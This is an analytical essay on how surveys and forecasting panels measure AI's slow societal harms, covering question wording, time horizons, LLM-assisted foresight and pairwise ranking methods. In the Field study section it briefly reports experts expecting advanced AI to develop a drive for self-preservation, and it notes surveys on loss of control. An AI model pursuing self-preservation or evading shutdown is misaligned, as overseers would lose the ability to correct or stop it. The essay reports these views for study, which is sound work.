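This is useful evidence that some AI researchers think of slow harms without prompting. But answers to an open question show what comes to mind first, and someone who wrote "misinformation" may also think extinction would be far worse. The London team valued the answers as a guide to current perceptions, not as predictions.

In a 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked much more specifically for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Half of the respondents gave 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The question's wording is broader than the adversarial collaboration's strict definition. Gradual disempowerment would count if it became permanent and severe enough. Nobody can tell how much of a 5% answer was for extinction and how much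 was for a world in which people survive without power.

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and about 2,800 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many were written from the perspective of people who already feared an AI catastrophe, and that in some, respondents had to assume that someone would build a machine that could outperform people at every task. If many others declined for the same reason, the sample leaned towards people who accepted the premise.

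Wording also affected the forecasts in the same survey. Some respondents estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. This gap is a reason to be wary of precise dates for something as loosely defined as the decline of trust.

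### Two years or ten

The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) shows how the same people rank risks over different periods. The Forum surveyed 1,302 people between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Of these, 38% came from business and 24% from universities, and the rest came mainly from governments, charities and international organisations. They picked the one risk out of 33 that they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. They also rated the "likely impact (severity)" of every risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten.

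| Risk | Most likely crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Societal polarisation | 4th | 3rd | 9th |
| Inequality | 10th | 7th | 7th |
| Erosion of human rights and civic freedoms | 7th | 8th | 16th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation, such as sanctions and tariffs (for comparison) | 1st | 1st | 19th |

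AI rose 25 places between the two-year and ten-year lists, more than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may have ranked it low over two years because they thought its effects were still distant, or because they counted them under more immediate risks such as war and misinformation. The second explanation can't be the main one, because war and misinformation were also on the ten-year list, where AI ranked fifth. So most respondents probably expected the worst effects after 2027. They answered more than a year ago, and a panel asked now might expect them sooner.

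Polarisation and misinformation ranked lower over ten years than over two, but respondents did not expect either to become less severe. According to the World Economic Forum, geoeconomic confrontation was the only risk they expected to do so. Suppose polarisation scored 4.8 over two years and 4.9 over ten, while six other risks rose from 4.5 to 5.2. Polarisation would drop six places, as it did in the survey, despite getting slightly worse. Several of the risks that overtook it in the survey were environmental, including biodiversity loss and critical changes to the climate and oceans.

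AI's eighth place for 2026 is harder to reconcile with its 30th place over a period that includes 2026. The likely reason is that the two rankings are calculated differently. About 4% of respondents (about 50 people) picked AI as the most likely crisis, which was enough for eighth place because votes were spread over 33 risks. The severity ranking uses the average of everyone's ratings, so 50 very worried people make little difference to it. This is probably also part of the reason overreliance ranked higher by concern than by severity in the Delphi study.

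The phrase "likely impact" also combines likelihood and severity, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept separate. A respondent could give a risk a 4 because they were sure of moderate damage or because they saw a small chance of ruin. Respondents were told to consider effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide, but the instructions set no thresholds for the seven levels. This avoids the Delphi scale's strange pairings, but each respondent had to decide what the levels meant.

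The list of risks suits slow harms a little better than the Delphi scale does. It defines a global risk as an event *or condition*, so a harm can count without happening at a particular time. Its definition of polarisation includes declining social stability and gridlock in decision-making, and that of misinformation includes growing distrust of facts and authority, but neither risk has to involve AI. The definition of adverse outcomes of AI covers harm to individuals, businesses, ecosystems and economies, but doesn't mention institutions or relationships. Someone who feared that AI would weaken the courts could have recorded this under AI, polarisation or the erosion of rights, or not recorded it at all.

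A separate survey in the same report shows that AI can also rank high over two years. Between March and June 2025, more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies each picked the five risks most likely to threaten their own country in the next two years. Adverse outcomes of AI came first in Germany and Kuwait and second in Ghana, but did not make the top five in France or Italy. German executives may have been thinking of their own companies, while the worldwide panel had to consider the whole world.

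### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks about events with exact thresholds. The institute, which also ran the adversarial collaboration, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. When it published *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts had answered, including 97 think-tank researchers, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. There was no separate group for historians or sociologists, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe would want on a panel about structural risks.

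Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panel members estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Respondents were most often thinking of critical infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

The public was much less worried than the experts here, the reverse of what Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2023. Opinions may have changed since, but the questions were also very different. A single plane crash caused by faulty AI at any time in the 25 years could pass the threshold of 50 deaths. An expert who considers all the ways that could happen may give a high estimate without being especially pessimistic about AI. Superforecasters, who supplied most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration,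 gave the highest estimate of the three groups.

If such an event happens, experts gave it a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these medians by the 62% median probability of the event gives 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though these figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. Most of the 62% therefore falls in the 2030s and 2040s.

The panel also considered a far larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Here the institute asked for separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030:

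| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Extending the horizon from 2030 to 2100 raises the probability tenfold if progress is rapid and 25-fold if it is slow. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute used the same threshold without specifying how fast AI would advance. AI experts gave a median of 12% by 2100, and superforecasters about 2%. These are close to the 10% and 2% that the 2026 experts gave for rapid and slow progress. The panels differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that some of the earlier gap between the groups came from different expectations about the speed of AI progress.

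Wording also matters in questions about scenarios. In an earlier wave, the institute asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had come closest to a given scenario. For one scenario the average answer was 23%, which the report at first presented as the probability of that scenario. Critics pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the text. The predicted share can differ from the probability because, if AI ended up on the border between two scenarios, 23% of the panel might choose one of them even if every expert had foreseen that outcome.

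Exact thresholds can also exclude events that most people would count. The panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

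### A countable measure of democracy

The slow decline of a court system would not count as any of these disasters, but one question in the June survey comes closer to measuring that kind of harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, scores countries on how democratic they are. It currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

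This is the most useful figure here for judging institutional failure, because it has a date, an indicator and a threshold. Experts who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would improve tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. Their argument gives the forecast a plausible mechanism, which a general question about "harm to democracy" lacks.

However, the index runs from 0 to 10, and a country counts as authoritarian only at 4 or below. A democracy could fall from 8 to 4.5, with compliant judges and a frightened press, without changing the number of authoritarian states. The index also doesn't measure whether people share, apologise or help strangers.

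The 25% is the probability that two democracies become authoritarian, for any reason, in a world where AI has advanced rapidly. It therefore includes cases that AI did not cause. To isolate the part due to AI, we would need the same experts' probability for an otherwise similar world where AI advanced slowly. If they gave 15% for that world, for example, the extra risk associated with rapid progress would be 10 percentage points.

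### Whether institutions keep up

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, reports on a survey that asked directly about institutions. Only 5% of the foreign-policy experts surveyed expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with the pace of AI development by 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented.

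These results are less bad for institutions than they sound. The experts were forecasting something close to what the MIT repository calls "governance failure", where the rules for AI don't keep up with it. A court that takes five years to understand a new technology may still decide most of its cases fairly. The 5% figure doesn't show how many experts expected courts to stop doing their job, and some of the other 95% may have pictured a permanent delay of a few months.

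The answers about power are closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Three-quarters of the experts expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state, and almost 70% thought that leading AI companies would be the most powerful of these by 2035. Their main concerns included democratic backsliding, labour market disruption and regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials who are supposed to oversee them. They were split over how many actors would be able to develop frontier AI, with 46% expecting a few and 54% expecting dozens.

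More than 70% thought that a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If governments mostly act after accidents, a slow decline that never causes one could continue for decades without a response.

Foreign-policy experts study states, treaties and rival powers, so it isn't surprising that they worry about who holds power. A panel of teachers or social workers might have said more about how people treat each other. The Council on Foreign Relations also reports the share of experts who expect an outcome, not how likely they think it is. If all 350 experts thought there was a 60% chance that companies would gain leverage over the state, the Council would report that 100% of them expect it.

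Two other surveys from the second half of 2026 measured attitudes to risk more than beliefs about what will happen. In November, Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. A researcher could want this because they see a 2% risk of extinction or a 90% risk of mass unemployment, so the result can't be converted into a probability of any outcome.

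The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, asked national security experts to compare the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the level they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. Its *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk at or above that level. The interview *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar result for loss of control. The answers depend on tolerance as well as estimated risk, so someone who estimates a 2% risk and tolerates 1% would answer "above", while someone who estimates 10% and tolerates 20% would answer "below" despite thinking the risk is higher.

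### Does knowing the arguments explain the spread?

Some experts may be unworried because they have never come across the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this pattern among 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. The participants rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety research and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

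The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. (The summary of the paper says that only 21% had heard of the idea, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.)

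Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that operators could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they knew more about safety research than the first group.

This doesn't show that learning about safety would make the first group worry more. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who work on safety usually chose that work because they think it matters. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics spent eight weeks with the arguments and could summarise them well, yet their estimates hardly changed. Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement among machine learning researchers, but it can't explain much of it among people like those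 sceptics.

The sample was also small, with only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited taking part. The average scores for safety researchers on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, so that group probably had seven members. They disagreed strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 out of 5 compared with 3.27 among academics. But they can't represent the whole field, because the group was so small and most of its members came from the same Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the work.

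Even within this survey, the wording of a question affects the impression of what respondents think. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated, but a campaigner on either side could quote one figure and leave out the other.

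The four safety ideas mainly concern making AI systems pursue the right goals and keeping them under control, so they have little to do with slow societal harms. Hartzog and Silbey, for example, could agree with every statement about AI's behavior in the "controllable tool" cluster and still expect AI to ruin the courts. A study of whether knowledge explains disagreement about slow harms would have to measure what experts know about how institutions decline and how habits of cooperation spread.

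### Four different meanings of 5%

The number 5% appears in four of these results, but it measures something different each time, so the matching figures don't show agreement. Among foreign-policy experts, 5% expect institutions to keep up with AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gives a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 and a 5% chance that at least five of the ten largest economies are authoritarian in 2040. In the 2023 survey, half of the AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

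Adjusting for the horizon can even reverse a comparison. The Delphi panel was probably more pessimistic than the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, although it gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and the institute's figure was 62%. The Delphi figure covers only the years to 2030, and the institute's experts would give roughly 16% for that period, even with an extra year. For physical harm, the Delphi threshold was also much higher, at over a million deaths instead of 50. Part of the difference may arise because the Delphi study used averages, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the institute used medians.

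Comparisons are safest within a single survey, where the same people answered questions with the same wording. When comparing different surveys, the reader has to check whether the event, deadline, condition and kind of number match before concluding that one panel is more worried than another.

| Study | Panel | Date and horizon | Question | Where slow harms came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 118 machine learning authors, 396 US voters | October 2023 | Likelihood and impact of 18 risks | Loss of knowledge grouped with accidents |
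| AI Impacts | About 2,800 AI researchers | 2023 | Probability of extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Included only if the result is permanent and severe |
| RAI UK | Over 4,000 AI researchers | Summer 2024, no deadline | Greatest worry, in their own words | Some named changes in norms and relationships |
| World Economic Forum | 1,302 leaders and experts | 2025, over two and ten years | "Likely impact" from 1 to 7 | Polarisation 3rd, then 9th; misinformation 2nd, then 4th |
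| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, superforecasters and the public | June 2026, to 2050 | Probability of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Not covered unless they cause such an event |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts and superforecasters | June 2026, to 2040 | Number of large economies classed as authoritarian | About a 25% chance of at least two more if AI progress is rapid |
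| Council on Foreign Relations | 350 foreign-policy experts | July 2026, to 2035 | Expectations about power and governance | 5% expect institutions to keep up |
| Sandle | AI researchers | Reported November 2026 | Preferred pace of frontier AI | Can't be separated from other reasons for slowing down |

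## Whether experts can foresee slow harms

In most of these surveys, experts judged harms that the organisers had already chosen, so they could not score a slow harm that nobody had thought of. Such harms are hardest to think of while a technology is new, which is also when people can most easily change its course. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and language models come up with systemic risks, which spread through connected parts of society beyond one user or firm. The models named more of these risks, but nobody has checked either group's predictions against what happened.

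### Three rounds of "what happens next?"

Both sides used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. Participants write a technology in the middle of a page and write what will follow from it in a ring around it. Then they do the same for each answer. Three rounds are usually enough to get from a product to its effects on society.

The researchers chose four uses of AI at different stages of development. Chatbot companions are already in wide use, and a soft toy that answers children's science questions was on sale in a test version. A "griefbot", which imitates a dead relative, was in small trials. A "death app", which would connect people considering assisted dying to providers, was only a concept.

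The team simulated the participants with six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well out of date. Each copy was given a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were risks, so the balance of risks and benefits depends partly on the attitudes the participants are given. The team ran the exercise 30 times for each use, and a run typically cost about seven cents.

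The 42 experts and 42 laypeople each did the task alone, using an online version of the wheel. Software engineers, product developers and designers worked on the chatbot, teachers and other education staff on the toy, psychologists on the griefbot, and doctors and nurses on the death app. In each group, 18 people could ask an AI for suggestions.

Another 290 experts then rated the results without knowing where each risk came from. Seven "domain leaders", four of whom were PhD candidates, also reviewed risks from the toy, the griefbot and the death app in interviews.

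One of the models' chains for the chatbot companion ends with a shortage of mental health professionals and health systems that can't cope in a crisis. The published list includes only those last two links, but the chain might start with lonely people taking their worries to a chatbot because it is cheap and always available. They book fewer therapy sessions, so clinics train fewer therapists. Ten years later, a flood leaves thousands of people needing more help than a chatbot can give, and the clinics don't have the staff. Institutions could fail in this way even if the chatbot worked well throughout.

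Each link is believable, but the whole chain is less likely than any single link. Suppose there is a 60% chance that chatbots reduce demand for therapists, a 50% chance that clinics then train too few therapists, and a 30% chance that the shortage then overwhelms clinics in a crisis. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9%. The researchers had told the models to state each consequence as "a present certainty", so the list does not show how likely each one is.

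### What the models and the people came up with

The average number of consequences per run ranged from 86 for the toy to 110 for the griefbot. Removing benefits and duplicates left 27 to 47 distinct risks per use. According to Fröhling and colleagues, unaided experts identified 7 to 17 risks per use and unaided laypeople 14 to 20. With AI suggestions, the experts identified 23 to 32 and the laypeople 13 to 23.

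The human counts are unreliable. A breakdown by category in the same paper shows 30 risks from the unaided experts for the chatbot companion, more than the 25 from the models. For the death app, it shows seven expert risks, although the paper lists 11.

The raters judged 93% of the models' risks to be systemic, and the leaders about 75%. For unaided people, the share ranged from 12% for the experts' griefbot risks to 43% for two of the laypeople's lists, apart from the experts' death app risks, which all counted as systemic. The gap is narrower in the average of individual ratings, which the paper gives for three of the uses:

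| Average rating | Models | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: judged systemic | 86% | 68% | 54% |
| Toy: likelihood, 1 to 5 | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.46 |
| Toy: severity, 1 to 5 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.26 |
| Griefbot: judged systemic | 78% | 52% | 66% |
| Griefbot: likelihood | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Griefbot: severity | 3.68 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| Death app: judged systemic | 78% | 63% | 63% |
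| Death app: likelihood | 3.79 | 3.81 | 3.69 |
| Death app: severity | 3.78 | 3.54 | 3.47 |

The researchers write in the main text that raters found the human risks more likely and more severe, but these averages mostly show no difference or the reverse. The models' risks scored higher on severity for all three uses, though only by about a quarter of a point compared with unaided people's risks. Different experts rated the two sets (170 for the models' risks and 120 for the people's), so some of these small gaps may be due to differences between the raters.

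Fröhling and colleagues also report that the human lists contained no political or economic concerns. They suggest that people notice large threats only when they feel personally exposed. If so, people would be poor at foreseeing slow societal harms, many of which develop through governments and labour markets.

But the researchers' own category counts contradict this. Unaided people produced 130 risks, of which 13 were economic and 2 political, or 12% in total. One expert, for example, feared that corporations would gain monopolies on assisted suicide. The models produced 110 risks, of which 7 were economic and 7 political, or 13% in total. The models named more political risks, but five of their seven were about the death app.

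Both sides missed the environment completely. It took the leaders to point out that mass-produced AI toys would add to electronic waste.

### Why leaders set some risks aside

The leaders rejected some of the models' risks as not systemic, for five main reasons:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Not specific to the use | Data breaches can happen with any AI product |
| Not plausibly caused by it | A leader doubted that griefbots could cause "a collapse of social cohesion" |
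| Too vague | "Changes in family values" could mean almost anything |
| Individual and not systemic | Families may fall out over assisted dying without wider disruption |
| Not harmful | International health services would expand |

Doubts about the cause matter especially for slow harms. One leader called it "a stretch" to blame companies like these for suicide rates. Someone could expect social cohesion to collapse by 2050 and still reject the risk because they think griefbots would have little to do with it. An expert who rejects a risk may therefore still think the harm is likely, which also makes risks harder to compare.

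The leaders' treatment of children's social skills is harder to defend. The models predicted that AI toys would leave many children with poor social skills, and that isolation and weaker social cohesion would follow. Of the items on the list, this is one of the closest to a decline in prosocial behaviour, since children who get little practice at sharing and apologising may do less of both as adults. One leader dismissed it because "life will find a way and there will be a contra movement".

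The researchers classified this objection as "individual and not systemic", but the leader was predicting that society would recover. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar prediction about institutions. Someone who expected no counter-movement could call the harm systemic on the same evidence, because a loss of social skills among millions of children is a change in society.

The two leaders who reviewed the toy also added a risk to the list. They feared that children raised with AI companions would talk and bond in ways that older people don't understand, which would divide families and communities. So they saw at least some changes in how children relate to others as more than a private matter.

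Leaders disagreed about the rest of the lists too. One judged 58% of the death app's risks to be systemic, and another judged 92% to be. Only two or three people reviewed each use, so replacing one reviewer could change the average a lot.

They were better at noticing what the models had missed, and added 19 risks across the three uses. For instance, a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so a school or the police might never find out. People who rely on a griefbot might find it harder to ask friends for help, which would also reduce prosocial behaviour because friends who don't know about a problem can't help with it.

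### A longer list may not be a better forecast

The models scored high on systemic risks partly because they followed instructions. In the third round, the models were asked for "systemic consequences", defined by their effects on markets, public health, security, rights or society as a whole, and the raters then used a very similar definition. If people got a less explicit prompt, that explains some of their lower scores.

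Wording alone can make a risk look systemic. One layperson wrote that the toy could cause "social difficulties in life", while the models wrote of "social skill deficits" that "become widespread among children". Both may describe much the same harm, but only the models' wording indicates its scale.

The choice of raters may also have raised the scores. The team kept only those who agreed that a preselected sample risk was systemic. This was a reasonable way to remove people who hadn't read the definition, but it also removed anyone who had read it and interpreted it more strictly.

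Some of the models' predictions are far-fetched, such as a chain for the toy that leads from narrow cultural views in childhood to international conflicts. Thirty runs produce more far-fetched ideas as well as more good ones, as does a bigger model. GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini, but nobody knows whether a larger share of them will come true.

Suppose AI toys cause eight slow harms over the next 20 years. A list of 30 risks contains four of them, and a list of ten contains three. The longer list includes one more of the harms, but it has 26 false alarms instead of seven. A regulator who can investigate all 30 risks would want the longer list, but one with the staff for only ten investigations would do better with the shorter one.

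A fair test would need old predictions about a technology whose effects are now known. The researchers mention Photoshop, which raised worries about doctored images in the 1990s, and link those worries to a later loss of trust in journalism. But they chose that example knowing how it turned out. Predictions from a current language model would have the same flaw, because its training text describes what happened. Researchers could instead use a model trained only on older text, or find lists of predictions that experts wrote decades ago. The track records of good forecasters don't replace such a test, since they mostly cover short-range questions.

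Models may still help people start brainstorming. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) describes a study in which human teams did a Futures Wheel exercise on AI chatbots. Teams that started from model-generated risks identified more second- and third-order risks than teams that started from practitioners' risks. This supports the division of labour that Fröhling and colleagues recommend, in which models widen the search and experts judge the results. But the result is again a count of ideas, and if everyone starts from similar models, they may all overlook the same things, as both sides did with the environment.

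### Do people think too abstractly about the distant future?

Fröhling and colleagues explain why people miss systemic risks mainly through construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or place, are unlikely, or involve people unlike themselves. For example, people think of a wedding as a celebration of love when it is a year away, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there. Slow societal harms are distant in several of these ways, so an expert may picture "weaker courts" in 2046 without working out which judges leave, who replaces them and what happens to their cases.

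Recent evidence for the theory is weak, even though the idea sounds plausible. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested it on 11,775 people in 78 laboratories in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing 19 everyday activities either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, they chose between a description of its purpose and a description of how to do it, such as "getting organised" or "writing things down" for making a list.

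People who imagined next year chose the description of purpose 9.41 times on average, compared with 9.09 times for those who imagined tomorrow. That is a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original 1998 study. Distance in place and low likelihood had no detectable effect. When participants considered people unlike themselves, the effect was the opposite of what was predicted, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for the descriptions of purpose sounding more positive.

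Other large tests were also discouraging. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, found an effect of time in the predicted direction, but Calderon and colleagues point out that it was much smaller than in the original studies. Another team repeated 20 randomly selected studies of the theory with larger samples, and 19 failed to replicate, according to the 2025 SIPS conference abstract *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*.

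In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the theory's defenders blame the multi-laboratory result on inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. Their reanalysis of some of the data and their new experiment both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention probably isn't the main problem, because the estimate stayed at 0.08 without the people who failed a comprehension check. A few bad translations would have made results vary more between laboratories than they did. But weak instructions could have shrunk the effect in every laboratory.

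Distance in time may make people's thinking slightly more abstract, but the effect looks too small to explain why experts would miss a decline that takes decades. The experiments also mostly involved people of student age thinking about everyday activities, which is very different from a political scientist forecasting the future of courts.

The Futures Wheel lists don't fit the theory neatly either. The death app was the most distant of the four technologies, yet laypeople listed concrete problems, such as family lawsuits and years of delay in court. The models wrote the abstract entries, such as "ethical decay" spreading through societies. The laypeople may have listed concrete problems because they thought only about the first few years. That would still be a failure of foresight, but a different one from thinking too abstractly.

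Other human limits may matter more. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments with simulated systems in which people misread feedback and gradual accumulation. Slow harms present a similar difficulty, because a small yearly fall in how often people make amends, like the one calculated earlier, hardly seems worth mentioning until it has added up. Fröhling and colleagues also cite research showing that people undervalue distant outcomes, but this is less relevant to foreseeing slow harms, because someone can correctly predict the state of the courts in 2046 and not care much about it.

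Making a distant risk feel close doesn't solve this problem, because an expert who has vividly imagined a country without working courts still has to estimate how likely it is. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used AI to help people imagine themselves in a future shaped by a long-term risk. The exercise made two such risks feel closer, but it changed people's attitudes less reliably.

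## How comparing risks in pairs changes the ranking

An expert may not know whether the chance of failing courts is 5% or 15%, but still know that failing courts worry her more than a blackout does. Pairwise comparison requires only judgements like this, made for many pairs of risks. Engineers have used it to estimate how often aircraft wires fail, but nobody appears to have published a Bradley–Terry ranking of AI's societal risks. There is therefore little direct evidence on how the method handles slow harms, though simple arithmetic shows how easily the ranking can change.

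### The case for pairs

Comparing risks in pairs lets experts say which is worse without turning a vague worry into a number. It also removes differences in how they use a scale. Suppose one expert rates a cyberattack, institutional failure and a decline in prosocial behaviour at 40, 30 and 20 out of 100, while a colleague rates them at 90, 85 and 80. The colleague's average is almost three times as high, perhaps only because she gives high numbers to everything. If they compared the same risks in pairs, their answers would be identical. But if she really is more worried, those answers wouldn't show it.

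Yamasaki (2026) notes in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* that surveys often ask people to compare two items at a time because ranking all of them is a burden.

Comparing risks in pairs doesn't settle disagreements about values. In the Delphi study, the organisers decided for the whole panel how many deaths equal the collapse of democracy, whereas in a pairwise survey each expert decides privately. This is fairer to the experts, but readers can't see what they decided. Comparing pairs also doesn't make a panel better at prediction. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accuracy, and those specialists would have the same limits in a pairwise survey.

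### From Thurstone to Bradley and Terry

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his model of paired comparisons in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies a little from one judgement to the next, so people usually choose the item that seems worse on average but sometimes choose the other, especially when the two are close. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula in 1952. In *A Paired Comparison Experiment for Gathering Expert Judgment* (2007), Mazzuchi, Linzey and Brunin describe these two models as the most cited and most used.

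The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive score, s. The chance that someone chooses item i over item j is

sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

When two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. An item with a score of 4 has an 80% chance of being chosen over an item with a score of 1, because 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

Thurstone's model uses a normal curve to turn the gap between two items into a chance of winning, and Bradley and Terry's uses the slightly different logistic curve. Yamasaki warns that either model can predict badly if people's choices follow some other curve, and proposes estimating the curve from the data. He tested this on football, baseball and tennis results, where there are plenty of matches. A survey of a few dozen experts would provide far fewer answers for estimating the curve.

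### Sixty experts and three risks

In this invented example, 60 experts compare three risks and say which is worse:

| Pair | Chose the first risk | Chose the second risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack or institutional failure | 36 | 24 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Institutional failure or prosocial decline | 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 |
| Cyberattack or prosocial decline | 45 | 15 | 3 to 1 |

Only the ratios between scores matter, so we can give prosocial decline a score of 1. Experts chose institutional failure over it by 2 to 1, so institutional failure scores 2. They chose a cyberattack over institutional failure by 1.5 to 1, so a cyberattack scores 1.5 × 2 = 3. We can check these scores against the remaining pair. The model predicts that experts will choose a cyberattack over prosocial decline in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75% of answers, and they did so in 45 of 60, which is exactly 75%.

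Real answers rarely fit this neatly. If the last row had been 50 to 10, no set of scores would have matched all three rows. The usual method, maximum likelihood, finds the scores that make the actual answers most probable. Here the scores would be about 4.0, 2.3 and 1, which predict splits of roughly 38 to 22, 42 to 18 and 48 to 12. Each predicted split is off by two experts, but the predicted total number of wins for each risk is right.

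Some studies publish the logarithms of the scores instead. On that scale 3, 2 and 1 become 1.10, 0.69 and 0, so the gap between the top two looks smaller than the gap between the bottom two, even though the experts' answers are the same.

### What the scores leave out

The scores of 3, 2 and 1 show only how the three harms rank, because the experts were asked only which is worse. They don't show how likely each harm is. The experts might think the chances are 30%, 20% and 10%, or 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, or something in a different order. The scores don't show how bad the harms are either, since 300, 200 and 100 would fit the answers equally well.

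The 3 means that three experts chose the cyberattack for every one who chose prosocial decline, not that they thought it was three times as bad. If all 60 experts thought the cyberattack was very slightly worse, they would choose it 60–0, and fitting the model would give an infinite score. If 30 experts thought the cyberattack was 100 times worse and the other 30 thought the reverse, the two risks would get equal scores. The gap in scores therefore depends on how many experts think one risk is worse, regardless of how much worse they think it is.

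With only 60 experts, a 36–24 result doesn't establish on its own that most similar experts would rank the cyberattack higher. The 95% confidence interval around that 60% share runs from about 48% to 72%. Publishing the scores without intervals could make the cyberattack's lead look more certain than it is.

### The question and the list

Organisers can change the ranking just by changing the criterion. Suppose an expert thinks a modest fall in helping is more likely than a collapse of the courts, but that the collapse would be worse. She would choose the fall in helping if asked which is more likely by 2036, and the collapse if asked which would be worse if it happened. If asked which concerns her more, she could choose either. In the Delphi study, overreliance ranked much higher by concern than by severity, although the two questions also used different formats.

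The results also depend on which risks are on the list. If the model is right, adding human extinction to the three risks should not change the 3 to 2 ratio between a cyberattack and institutional failure. But organisers often convert scores into shares of the total, which here would be 50%, 33% and 17%. If extinction had a score of 6, the shares of the original three would fall to 25%, 17% and 8%. A newspaper could then report that concern about institutions had halved, although no expert had changed an answer. Adding extinction might also change how experts judge the other risks, in which case the ratios could change too.

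Splitting a risk can have a larger effect on rank. Suppose the organisers replace "cyberattack" with separate attacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and water systems. If experts consider each of these worse than institutional failure, institutional failure drops from second place to fifth. The organisers could instead split institutional failure into failing courts, legislatures, schools and newspapers. Each part is narrower than the whole, so it may lose comparisons that the whole would have won. Experts who fear that all four will fail together also can't record that concern.

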